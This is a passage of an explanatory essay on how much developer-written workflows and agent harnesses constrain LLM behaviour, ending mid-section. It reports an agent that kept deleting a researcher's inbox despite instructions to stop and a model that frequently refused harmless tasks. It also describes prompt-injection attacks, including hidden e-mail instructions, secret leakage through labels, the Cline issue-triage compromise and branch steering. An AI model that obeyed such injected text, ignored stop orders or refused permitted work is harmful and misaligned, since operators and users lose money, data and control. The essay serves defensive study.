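# Augmented, harnessed and unharnessed deployments of language models: how far developer-defined workflows constrain AI behaviour

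## What do augmented, harnessed and unharnessed mean?

Businesses build large language models, which take in text and produce text, into software that sorts mail, answers customers, writes programs and operates other programs. They differ widely in how much they leave to the model. In a blog post of 26 July 2026, the software developer Paul Hammant proposed names for three arrangements. In an *augmented* deployment, the model performs one step in a sequence that a developer wrote. In a *harnessed* deployment, the model plans the steps, inside software that can reject what it produces. In an *unharnessed* deployment, the model also plans the steps, but nothing outside the model checks the result before it takes effect.

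These labels are one practitioner's and not standard terms, and each of the three words already has other meanings. The mechanisms they describe are less disputed.

### How a model comes to act

The simplest use of a model is a single call, in which a program sends it a prompt and gets text back. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Irene Weber, 2026) separates the prompt into a standing instruction, context (such as the conversation so far) and the task itself.

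That exchange has no effect on the outside world, so a developer who wants the model to do things gives it *tools*, which are functions that, say, look up an order or send an email. The prompt describes each tool and how to call it. To use one, the model includes a *tool call* in its reply, which is a request in an agreed format with the details filled in. The surrounding software, which holds any passwords needed, reads the request and runs the function. It can then send the result to the model in a new prompt, and the model uses it to write its answer. Ordinary code therefore always runs between a model's request and any effect of that request, and the developer can choose whether to put a check there.

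An *agent* repeats the cycle. The model receives a goal, requests a tool, gets the result, and uses it to choose the next tool, until it signals that the task is complete. Researchers call this a reason-and-act loop. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that the loop ends even if the model never signals completion.

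In a *workflow*, the developer fixes the sequence of steps in code. The code may branch, and some steps may call a model, but no model composes the sequence while it runs. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, Jia'an Liu writes that developers using this design treat the model as a high-quality but unreliable subroutine and embed it in a pipeline they have verified.

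The software that runs an agent's loop is the *harness*. On each round it assembles the prompt, shortens the history if it is too long, extracts the tool calls from the model's reply, applies any permission rules, runs the calls, adds the results to the history and keeps a record. Liu divides these jobs into eight layers. Liu also distinguishes the harness from the *environment*, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and from the *platform*, the commercial channel through which a customer gets it. Unlike a workflow, which specifies the steps, a harness on this account specifies the conditions under which the model may choose its own.

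A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In all of these arrangements, it may therefore follow an instruction in an e-mail, web page or file as though its operator had written it. This is called *prompt injection*. The person who writes the instruction doesn't need access to the system, only a way to get text in front of the model. Anyone can do that by e-mailing a business that uses a model to answer its customers.

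### One refund, handled in three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for 40 euros back.

In the augmented version, the shop's code passes the message to a model with an instruction to reply with one of four labels: refund, delivery, technical or other. If the label is "refund", the code finds the order, compares the purchase date with the returns policy, and either refunds the 40 euros or puts the case in a clerk's queue. The model has no tools or access to the customer's account, and it does nothing further after returning the label. Anthropic's guide uses almost the same example, sorting refund requests from general questions and technical support, to illustrate a workflow pattern it calls routing.

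In the harnessed version, the model gets a goal, to resolve the complaint, and tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing e-mails, and it decides which steps to take. It might look up the kettle order, ask the customer for a photograph, and then request a refund of 40 euros. The harness checks the amount against the shop's limit, say 50 euros, and runs the call. If the model requests 400 euros, the harness holds the call until a clerk approves or rejects it. The model chooses every step, but neither the model nor a customer's e-mail can change the limit, which is set in the harness's code.

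In the unharnessed version, the same model has the login to the shop's payment account and an instruction to keep customers happy, with no limit and no clerk. Some software still runs the loop, but it carries out any refund the model requests, whether for 40 euros or 400, and whether to one person or to everybody who bought a kettle that month. If a customer's e-mail includes a line telling the assistant to repay all past orders, the shop keeps its money only if the model happens to ignore that line.

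All three versions could use the same model. The code around it differs, and so does the worst outcome that a single bad reply can produce. In the augmented shop, a wrong label can trigger a refund that the customer never asked for, but only on that customer's order and only if the returns policy allows it. The harnessed agent can pay out up to 50 euros by mistake, or more if a clerk approves it, and the unharnessed agent can pay out all the money in the account.

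### Hammant's chart

Hammant also used a refund example to arrive at his three names, in *Build-time AI vs Run-time AI*, a post of 20 July 2026. A customer asks for a refund. The agent plans, looks up the customer's record and issues the refund, and the services it calls write the audit log and update the database, as they would for any caller. The agent has changed several of the company's records without changing itself, and no one has committed anything to version control, the system in which programmers store and review successive versions of their files. Hammant called this run-time AI. His build-time AI works on files that specify later behaviour: source code, prompts, tests and policies. He combined these two categories with the familiar progression from conversational to workflow to agentic systems, which gave him a table with six cells.

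Within a week he was dissatisfied with the table. Too many products fell on both sides of its dividing line, and the differences that interested him were between products in the same cell. He made a chart to replace the table, with help from Claude, Anthropic's model.

Hammant, in *AI Systems by Artifact Left Behind and Execution Control*, places each product on two axes. The vertical axis is about who sets the sequence. At the bottom the developer defines the actions and their order, and at the top the model chooses both. The horizontal axis is about what the system leaves behind that a person could inspect afterwards, and it has six waypoints:

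- Chat Log: a transcript, and whatever the user copies out of it.
- Versioned Artifacts: files such as program code, which people can review before they count and can revert.
- Media Library: generated images or video, durable but with little that reads them yet.
- Change Specific: records on which other systems depend, as in a customer database.
- Change Anything: traces wherever the system happened to reach.
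- Become: the model behaves as the application itself, so the document may survive but no reviewable program produced it.

Systems tend to fall along a diagonal from lower left to upper right. The lower right corner is empty, and Hammant argues that it must be, because a developer cannot write out a sequence in advance if nobody has declared its results.

Hammant shows the three containment levels as an overlay on this chart, not a third axis, and gives each a one-line caption. The augmented model fills a slot in a sequence that somebody else wrote. The harnessed model plans, but within "a declared rig with a review gate". The unharnessed model plans in the same way, but nobody has declared the rig. Two further overlays mark when a person can veto an output and how quickly people notice and repair an error.

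The refund example shows how the axes differ from the levels. The augmented and harnessed shops both leave a refund in the payment records, so both belong at Change Specific, but the augmented shop is low on the chart and the harnessed shop is higher. If the shop removes the limit and gives the system the account login, the system also moves to the right, because no one specifies any longer which records it will change.

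Most of what Hammant calls augmented is older software with a model added. His example is Zapier, a service that links web applications by rules of the form "when X happens, update system Y" and now includes model calls as steps in those rules. He believes that most organisations choose this pattern and that people discuss it least. He may well be right, but he gives no figures.

Hammant labels the chart "Placement is editorial, not measured", and writes in the post that he would defend the clusters and the general diagonal but no individual coordinate. The right-hand end is based on one shipping product and one experiment. The chart also gives each product one dot and one veto state, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the scheme, because the level of constraint can depend on the task. Hammant cites an operations team that lets its agent diagnose faults but not decide on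 the remedy, and a programmer who supervises the same tool loosely on routine code and tightly on payments. It is therefore better to treat a containment level as describing a deployment rather than a product, and sometimes only one action within a deployment.

### What counts as a harness

OpenClaw is an open-source general-purpose assistant that runs continuously on its owner's machine. Hammant classifies it as unharnessed, while Liu's report lists it as a harness. Neither disputes how the software works, so the disagreement is about what "harness" means.

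Liu defines an agent harness as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action, maintains state between model calls, constrains the selection of actions, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. The requirement for constraints does not exclude OpenClaw, because a constraint can be as minimal as a limit on the number of rounds, which Liu found in every harness he reviewed. Such a limit ends a runaway loop but does not prevent a 400-euro refund in round two. Liu also uses "unharnessed agent" in his own sense, in a table of failures that a harness prevents, to describe an agent that forgets its state, loops indefinitely, mishandles credentials and leaves no audit trail. Taken strictly, an agent without a harness hardly exists, since something has to run the loop.

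Hammant's test for a harness is whether anything checks the output before it takes effect. Liu mentions an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. He treats the case as a failure at the harness layer, but by Hammant's test the agent had no harness.

Other writers use "harness" differently. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the software author Martin Fowler's website, starts from a common shorthand in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model. It treats that definition as too broad and narrows it, for people who use coding agents, to *guides* and *sensors*. Guides, such as a file of coding conventions, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors, such as automated tests, inspect what it has done and prompt it to correct itself. The article also separates the harness that the maker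 of a coding agent builds in from the outer one that a team adds for its own code. Hammant says he roughly follows this usage, which he associates with the consultancy Thoughtworks, but applies a looser test. He cares less about how well someone built the harness than about whether it exists and checks anything. His test is stricter in one respect, because a team with excellent guides but no sensors would fail it, despite having built part of a harness in the article's sense.

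Six days earlier, in his post of 20 July, Hammant himself had used "harness" more narrowly, to mean the version-controlled, deployable specification of an agent's behaviour. This is a folder of prompts, tool settings and guardrails that programmers review like any other code, and the live conversation is only a consequence of running it. In August, Breunig (2026) proposed in *Harnesses are situated agents* that the best definition of a harness is a "situated agent", so that the word refers to the agent in its setting rather than to what surrounds the agent. Liu concedes that the terminology is recent and contested.

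From here on, *harness* keeps its broad sense of the software around an agent's model, and *harnessed* follows Hammant's test of 26 July. An agent is harnessed only if a test, a rule or a person outside the model can reject its output or action before it counts. Where his caption and his test pull apart, the test decides. (Neither the chart nor the post spells out what makes a rig "declared", and OpenClaw's code is public, so in one sense nothing could be more declared.)

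The test has its own drawbacks. It can't classify a product on its own, because the result depends on how the deployer sets it up and uses it. An OpenClaw installation that required approval for every payment would pass, at least for payments, while a respectable coding agent would fail if its owner had switched off the approvals and shipped its work unread. The test also includes customer-service agents whose vendor built the harness and whose buyer can see little of it, as Hammant acknowledges. And it gives a yes or no answer about something that comes in degrees. For example, a 50-euro limit checks the amount but not whether the kettle was ever broken.

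"Augmented" also has conflicting meanings. Anthropic's guide calls its basic building block the "augmented LLM", a language model to which a developer has added search, tools and memory. Hammant uses "augmented" in almost the opposite way, for an existing product to which a developer has added a model, even if the model itself gains nothing. Anthropic's augmented LLM becomes an agent when it runs in a loop and chooses its own tools. In *Building effective agents*, a short commentary of 20 December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison said he liked the term "augmented LLM" partly because he had seen people call such a model an agent even when it wasn't running in a loop.

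### Other ways to sort the same systems

Anthropic's guide makes the best-known distinction in this area, between workflows and agents. It defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths orchestrate models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model dynamically directs its own process and use of tools. Willison, who had long complained that people assume everyone shares their own definition of "agent", praised the guide for stating one and keeping to it. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later Anthropic e-book, keeps this distinction.

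This distinction is based on who directs the steps, which is also Hammant's vertical axis. It separates the shop's classifier from the shop's two agents but does not account for the refund limit. Anthropic's guide recommends guardrails and testing in closed-off environments, but they are not part of the definition. The boundary can also be unclear. One of the guide's five workflow patterns is the orchestrator with workers, in which a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and hands them to other models. Weber notes that some authors count this arrangement as autonomous because a model determines how many calls the system makes.

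*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University with example systems current to June 2025, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's role. An *operator* makes the plans and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback on what the agent is doing but cannot take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay's main claim is that developers choose the level. They can require a capable agent to consult the user often, or let a less capable one run alone on simple tasks.

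On this scale, the shop's harnessed agent has an approver, at least for refunds above the limit, and the unharnessed one has an observer at most. If the classifier runs overnight with nobody at a desk, it ranks near the top because no user is involved, even though it is the most tightly constrained of the three. The essay describes a similar case, an agent that can only call a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background, as having low *agency* (little capacity to act) and high autonomy. Automatic checks don't affect the ranking, since a spending limit in code involves no user. In the essay, "user" means only whoever issues the initial request. In the shop that is the customer with the kettle; the clerk who approves the refund works for the shop and so isn't the user.

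The essay offers a procedure for measuring autonomy, which Hammant does not. An evaluator runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no help and rates it at the observer level if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until it reaches that rate. I doubt very much that this score is independent of capability. A better model needs less help and so gets a higher level, even though the essay's thesis is that a developer can set autonomy independently of capability.

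In an October 2026 paper, Weber examines whether trade names such as "copilot" and "agent" correspond to real differences in construction. Drawing on 22 systems, Weber describes seven recurring forms by their architecture, when the user can intervene, the number of model calls per task, and the use of tools. A chat product makes one call per turn, and the user judges each answer. A workflow makes a fixed number of calls set by the process, with optional checkpoints for people. A copilot typically makes two calls, one to detect what the user wants and one to carry it out, and the user sees the result of each action. A coding agent makes an open-ended number of calls, and the user sees only the final result. Weber finds that vendors use the names fairly consistently, and that their recent move from "copilot" to "agent" coincides with a move from single steps that the user confirms to multi-step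 tasks where the user sees only the outcome. A single author coded the systems, often from vendors' own descriptions, and Weber makes no claim about how common each form is.

Two of Weber's choices matter when reading the paper alongside Hammant. First, Weber uses "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, so even the shop's four-label classifier is an agent. Second, Weber sets aside guardrail agents, the supervising models that inspect other models' inputs and outputs and block what breaks a rule, reasoning that a developer can add them to any architecture without altering it. That is fair as a description of architecture, but it omits much of what separates a harnessed agent from an unharnessed one.

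| Classification | What it measures | Model only labels the message | Agent with limit and approval | Agent with credentials, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammant | Who sets the sequence, and whether anything checks the output before it counts | Augmented | Harnessed | Unharnessed |
| Anthropic | Whether code or the model directs the steps | Workflow | Agent | Agent |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | How far the user takes part | Observer, if it runs unattended | Approver, above the limit | Observer |
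| Weber | How developers build the system and where the user intervenes | AI-enhanced workflow | Reason-and-act loop with a checkpoint | Reason-and-act loop |

Real systems often combine these categories. Liu reports that production deployments increasingly put harnessed agents at particular points inside an outer workflow. The shop might well do the same, with fixed code sorting the mail and passing only disputed refunds to an agent with a spending limit. Weber suggests classifying such hybrids by the layer that the user meets, and recording what is nested inside as a property of the parts. That suits a survey of products, but the agent's containment level is the one that matters for judging what can go wrong, because a plain web form may have an agent behind it that can move money.

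## What does a developer-defined workflow prevent?

The shop's message classifier is hard to abuse because its developer made several separate decisions: a fixed order of steps, a short list of labels, checks in code, a payment step with narrow powers, and no tools for the model that reads the e-mail. A developer can make any one of these without the others, and a workflow with only a fixed order of steps is much easier to abuse than the shop's.

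### Fixed steps

When the sequence is in code, the model's replies cannot add, skip or reorder steps. A customer's e-mail may tell the model to refund first and check the purchase date later, but the code still checks the date first. A reply can still affect which branch the code takes and, if the developer allowed it, how many times a loop repeats.

The order of steps in a workflow can itself be a protection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents that receive a fixed plan before they read anything untrusted, and whose tool calls all pass through a monitor that can withdraw tools. If such an agent reads a stranger's e-mail, then a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send messages, an instruction hidden in the e-mail can make it send the secret first. If the agent remembers anything private from an earlier session, even giving up that ability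 before reading the secret is too late, and it has to do so before opening the e-mail.

Dongol proves a general version in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, the attacker gains nothing from the injection, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools also prevents an agent from answering the e-mail when that is its task. Dongol also notes that a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition of security, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

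### Four labels

Restricting a model to four labels works reliably only if something outside the model enforces the restriction. A prompt can instruct the model to answer with one word, but an injection can override that instruction. Code can compare the reply with the list of labels and discard anything else. Constrained decoding is stricter because it prevents the model from producing a fifth label at all. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue a permitted reply. Developers use the same technique to enforce a *schema*, a description of the fields that a reply must contain and the type of value each may hold.

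Suppose someone emails the shop with hidden text that takes complete control of the model. The sender can still only choose between "refund", "delivery", "technical" and "other", and the developer wrote what happens after each. If the sender forces the label "refund", the code looks up the order and the purchase date, just as it would if the sender had asked for a refund.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, make the same point about a system that looks through files for invoices. If the model may only answer yes or no for each file, a malicious file can at worst get itself marked as an invoice, and its author could achieve that by supplying an invoice. Dongol turns the idea into a definition. An agent is *relatively secure* if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker could not also have learnt from the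 same agent with a model that never obeys untrusted text. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes, even when an injection triggers the sending, because a polite request would have obtained the calendar too. (Whether the owner should have set it up that way is another matter.)

The shop's figure of four outcomes per message depends on each call containing only one message, a detail that a diagram would probably omit. If the shop puts fifty e-mails into one prompt to save money, a hostile e-mail can change the labels of the other forty-nine.

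Developers also have to be careful where the code sends the original text, because labelling an e-mail does not remove an injection from it. If every e-mail marked "technical" goes to a second model that writes a reply, that model receives the injection too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop whose chatbot has a classifier in front of it to block questions that aren't about furniture. The classifier gives one verdict on the whole message, so a customer who asks about a sofa and something unrelated in the same message can get both questions through.

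Finally, the prompt shouldn't contain secrets, because restricting the output to four labels slows a leak but doesn't prevent it. Each choice of label carries two bits of information. If the prompt included a four-digit PIN, and the sender could tell from the shop's response which label the model had chosen, seven messages would be enough to reveal the PIN, since 4⁷ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 PINs.

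An attacker can do far more with a slot that returns free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token reply can take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. The possible harm depends on where the text goes. A draft that a clerk checks first is fairly safe. But some chat windows load images automatically, and a reply containing an image address can then send a customer's data to whoever runs the server at that address, even if the model has no tools.

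Schemas fall anywhere between these extremes. A field for a whole number of euros from 0 to 50 has 51 possible values, while a field called "comment" is free text, even within a structured schema. For a coding assistant that has to consult untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a separate model convert the documentation into a list containing only functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They say an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion if the format is strict enough, which is a weaker claim than they can make about a yes-or-no answer.

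### Checks in code and narrow credentials

A schema checks only the form of a reply, while validation code can compare the reply with other records. If the shop's model also extracted an order number and an amount, the code could reject an order number that belongs to another customer, or an amount greater than the price paid. Any value that breaks no rule still passes, including errors the developer didn't anticipate.

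*Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) applies this to engineering specifications. In one example, a model proposes a speed for an automated car in heavy rain. Code calculates a stopping distance of 82 metres, compares it with a visibility of 30 metres, and rejects the proposal however persuasively the model has worded it. The rules are in files that neither the model nor an ordinary user can change while the system runs.

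Zhang also tested what happens when developers leave the check to the model. On a task with contradictory requirements, GPT-4o was 90% accurate when the prompt told it to look for a contradiction and 0% accurate when the prompt didn't. The exact figures matter little because this is a single author's test, on a model that is now old, of a problem that his own framework solves. But Zhang acknowledges that the system will also reliably enforce a flawed rule. He recommends testing every set of rules on known good and bad examples before anyone relies on it.

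If a workflow's checks fail, its credentials still limit what it can do. In the shop's workflow, the payment step could hold a key that permits only refunds on existing orders, so even a badly wrong instruction could not send money to a new account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same for customer-service bots, which should be unable to open another customer's orders during a session. Narrow credentials don't prevent misuse of the permissions they grant, and permissions that are harmless on their own can do harm in combination. The paper's example is an assistant that tidies a user's files and may use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A prompt injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

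A stricter arrangement gives the model's side of the system no credentials. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the model propose an action, such as sending an invoice to a named approver. A policy engine approves or refuses that exact request. A separate executor, the only component that can reach the e-mail service, then checks that nothing has changed since the approval and blocks the request if the recipient differs by even one character. The model receives only a reference number and a short summary, not the full invoice.

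Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as banking, messaging and travel booking, in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. They acknowledge that the executor cannot tell whether an approved action was the right one. If the policy is too coarse, an action that sends the wrong invoice to the wrong colleague can pass every check.

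### A command line in the slot

The open-source coding assistant Cline, for example, had a workflow that fixed the order of steps but did little else to constrain the model. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a model, Claude, to an automated workflow on GitHub, the site that hosts their code, to triage issues, which are bug reports and requests from outsiders. An issue arrived, the model read it, and the issue got a response, so on a diagram the workflow would have looked as constrained as the shop's classifier.

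In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could take over the model by writing text in an issue. Three permissions made this dangerous. Anybody with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue. The model had a command line, so it could run any program on the triage machine. And the triage job shared a cache of build files with the job that published Cline's releases and held the credentials for doing so. An issue could therefore affect software that developers install on their own computers. Eight days after the disclosure, someone used a compromised credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's package, which installed the OpenClaw assistant on the computers of people who downloaded it.

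Triage doesn't need any of those permissions. If the model had only read the issue and returned one of a dozen labels, which code then applied, the same stranger could only have influenced which label was chosen. Cline's maintainers had in effect put an agent in a slot. The developers set the sequence of steps around the slot, but a model with a command line can write its own sequence inside it. How far a workflow constrains a model depends on what the slot's output can cause, and a diagram of the workflow shows very little of that.

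### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Many useful tasks require a model to do more than output a label. An assistant that answers e-mail must both read messages from strangers and send its own, and injections exploit that combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that models will remain vulnerable and ask how to build systems around them. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

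The strictest pattern is the *action selector*. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as showing a customer the link to their last order, and never receives the result, so text in the order records can't influence the model. The shop's classifier is close to this pattern, except that the untrusted text is the request itself. But developers have to think of every action in advance, and the system loses most of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

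*Plan-then-execute* allows more. The model writes a list of tool calls before the software fetches any outside data. If the user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and e-mailing one named address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the e-mail that the boss receives.

The paper suggests *map-reduce* for work on many documents. An isolated model reads each document and returns something that cannot carry an instruction, such as a yes, a number or a category, and another step combines the answers. *Context minimisation* deals with a hostile user rather than a hostile document. The software turns the user's request into a database query, for example, and then deletes the request. If the user demanded a large discount on a car, that demand is no longer in the prompt when the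 model writes the reply.

The remaining two patterns go back to an idea that Simon Willison published in April 2023. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's instructions and has tools, but never sees untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, so the privileged model can write "display summary 1 to the user" without reading summary 1. Ordinary software inserts the summary just before displaying it.

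This design stops instructions in an e-mail from reaching the model that can act, but the contents of the variables can still be false. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return a different one. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

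### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described this flaw in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and proposed a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. CaMeL is also the main example of the sixth pattern, *code-then-execute*, in which the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces a request through CaMeL. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the e-mail, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and tags every value with its source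 and who may read it. Because the e-mail came from outside, the address taken from it also counts as untrusted. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow messages only to trusted recipients. It sends the message if Bob's address is known, and otherwise can stop and ask the user.

CaMeL thus separates two controls that the dual-model pattern leaves mixed. The program fixes which actions happen, and the tags limit which data may flow into them. Neither control relies on the model recognising an attack, which is why Willison was so enthusiastic. A detector that catches 99% of injections offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying until one gets through.

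The design limits this protection. It assumes that the user's own request is honest, so it does not protect a user who pastes in text from a malicious website. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that each tool has its own policy function, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. They add that CaMeL does not inspect its final output to the user. A document summary could repeat an instruction to forward the file to an outside address, and the user might follow it.

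Tallam and Miller also describe how a program's behaviour can leak secrets. If the number of times a program fetches a web page matches a secret number, anyone who can see the page's access log can learn the secret by counting the requests. They work for a company that sells security, and most of their remedies are proposals, but the gaps they list do result from the design.

### What CaMeL costs

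Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, and attribute many of the failures to its treating all untrusted data as equally risky. *Kairos* (2026) reports a lower rate from a later rerun by another group. One of the agents tested completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 87.0% with no defence, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 28.3% to 0.4% with CaMeL. When the material contained planted instructions, the same agent completed 37.0% of its tasks with CaMeL and 72.0% with no defence.

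The security result is what CaMeL's design would predict. The completion rates call for more caution, because *Kairos* proposes a rival system, which left little incentive to get the best performance out of CaMeL. *Kairos* reports that its own defence kept completion of ordinary tasks at 85.1% and let through 2.7% of attacks. That could be a better trade-off for many deployers, but real attackers adapt in ways a benchmark's fixed set of attacks does not capture. The case for CaMeL was that an injection cannot add an action to the program, and a low success rate for known attacks is only weak evidence of that.

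Better models seem to lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

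The margins of error are between six and nine percentage points, so GPT-5.5's loss could be close to zero. The weakest model lost more than two thirds of its completed tasks. Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit the trend, and refusals may be part of the reason. On another set of 97 tasks, it frequently refused harmless requests. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

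A workflow that fixes its plan before reading untrusted text rules out some tasks, however capable the model is. If the user asks an assistant to do everything on the to-do list in this morning's e-mail, the plan can't include the right actions because they are written in the e-mail. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem across defences that check tool calls, which tend to block legitimate context-dependent instructions because those instructions resemble attacks.

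According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, with GPT-4o as the model. Since vendors charge by the token, the bill rises roughly in proportion.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that defences of this kind cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they object to the usual comparison. It stops the defended agent whenever an action breaks a policy, while the undefended agent may do anything. They argue that nobody should run an undefended agent that way in practice, and that a deployer would have a person approve its consequential actions. A fair comparison would therefore count the approvals each agent needs to finish the same work. By that measure, even a basic system of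 tags reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. This measure seems right for deployers who have someone approving actions, but the result is less reassuring for those who want the system to run unattended.

### Loosening the plan

Most of the newer work aims to recover the lost tasks while keeping the separation. Kolluri and colleagues build on FIDES, a system related to CaMeL that plans one step at a time. The FIDES planner may open a variable and read the untrusted text, but from then on the planner counts as untrusted and the policies restrict what it can do. Their agent, Prudentia, takes these rules into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so a to-do list of ten items requires one question instead of ten. With no human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

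*Twin Agent* (2026) moves further from the fixed plan. One agent explores the untrusted material and may send only short hints to a second agent, which does the acting. Longer hints allow more tasks to be completed but leave more room for an injection, the same tradeoff as between a label and free text. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks, but concedes that the design offers no formal guarantee and that a stronger attack might defeat it.

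*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applies the strict design where it seemed least likely to work, in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks again before every click, but here the planner never sees the screen. It writes one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects might arise, and a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models, which is respectable given that the planner cannot see the screen, though few people would choose to use an agent with that loss of performance.

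A web page could not add an action to the program, but it could affect which of the prepared branches ran. The paper calls this *branch steering*. In one example, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The quarantined model reported a cookie notice, so the program ran its branch for dismissing one, and the click took the browser to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code does not reliably prevent branch steering, because the attacker may have written that code too. A second model can check the first model's answer, but the paper reports that small changes to an image's pixels can lead the first model to give a wrong answer that looks right to the checker.

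### Valid but false

The fake cookie notice worked because a well-formed answer was untrue, and the same problem arises in workflows without an attack. A customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and the courier was rude, and the model returns "delivery", which constrained decoding guarantees is one of the four permitted labels. Every later step runs correctly, and the customer gets an apology about the courier and no refund. Similarly, a schema can require a field to contain a date but can't detect that the date comes from the wrong invoice.

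Zhang calls the engineering version "compliant hallucinations", meaning specifications that read well and have the right structure but contain a physical contradiction. Validation code can catch some of these errors, for example by recalculating a stopping distance, but it can't catch errors where there is no independent record to check against. The shop's database can show that a customer bought a kettle in March, but not whether the kettle was cracked.

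Several of the case studies in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues end with this kind of failure. In their system for screening job applicants, an isolated model reads each CV and returns a few fixed fields, so a hostile CV cannot damage a rival's chances. It can still overstate its author's years of experience, as any dishonest CV can. The failure is more troubling in their chatbot for medicine leaflets, which shows users only passages copied from the leaflet to prevent invented medical advice. A manipulated search can still leave out the passage that says who must not take the drug.

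Fixed workflows may also let such errors go unnoticed for longer. Weber notes that these workflows typically start on a schedule or in response to an event and then run unattended, and that people inspect intermediate results only at the checkpoints a developer has provided. A false label looks like any other label in the log, and the harm it causes depends largely on how long it stays there.

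## What does a harness check while an agent works?

An agent chooses its next step as it works, so its harness must be able to check any action the model requests. In a workflow, the developer knows which step comes next and can put a check before it.

Suppose the online shop wrongly refuses returns on the last permitted day, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the page responsible. The agent reads some files and changes a line. To clear out old build files before testing, the model requests the shell command `rm -rf build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. This is probably harmless here, but the same command with a different directory name could delete the shop's order records.

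### One command through the harness

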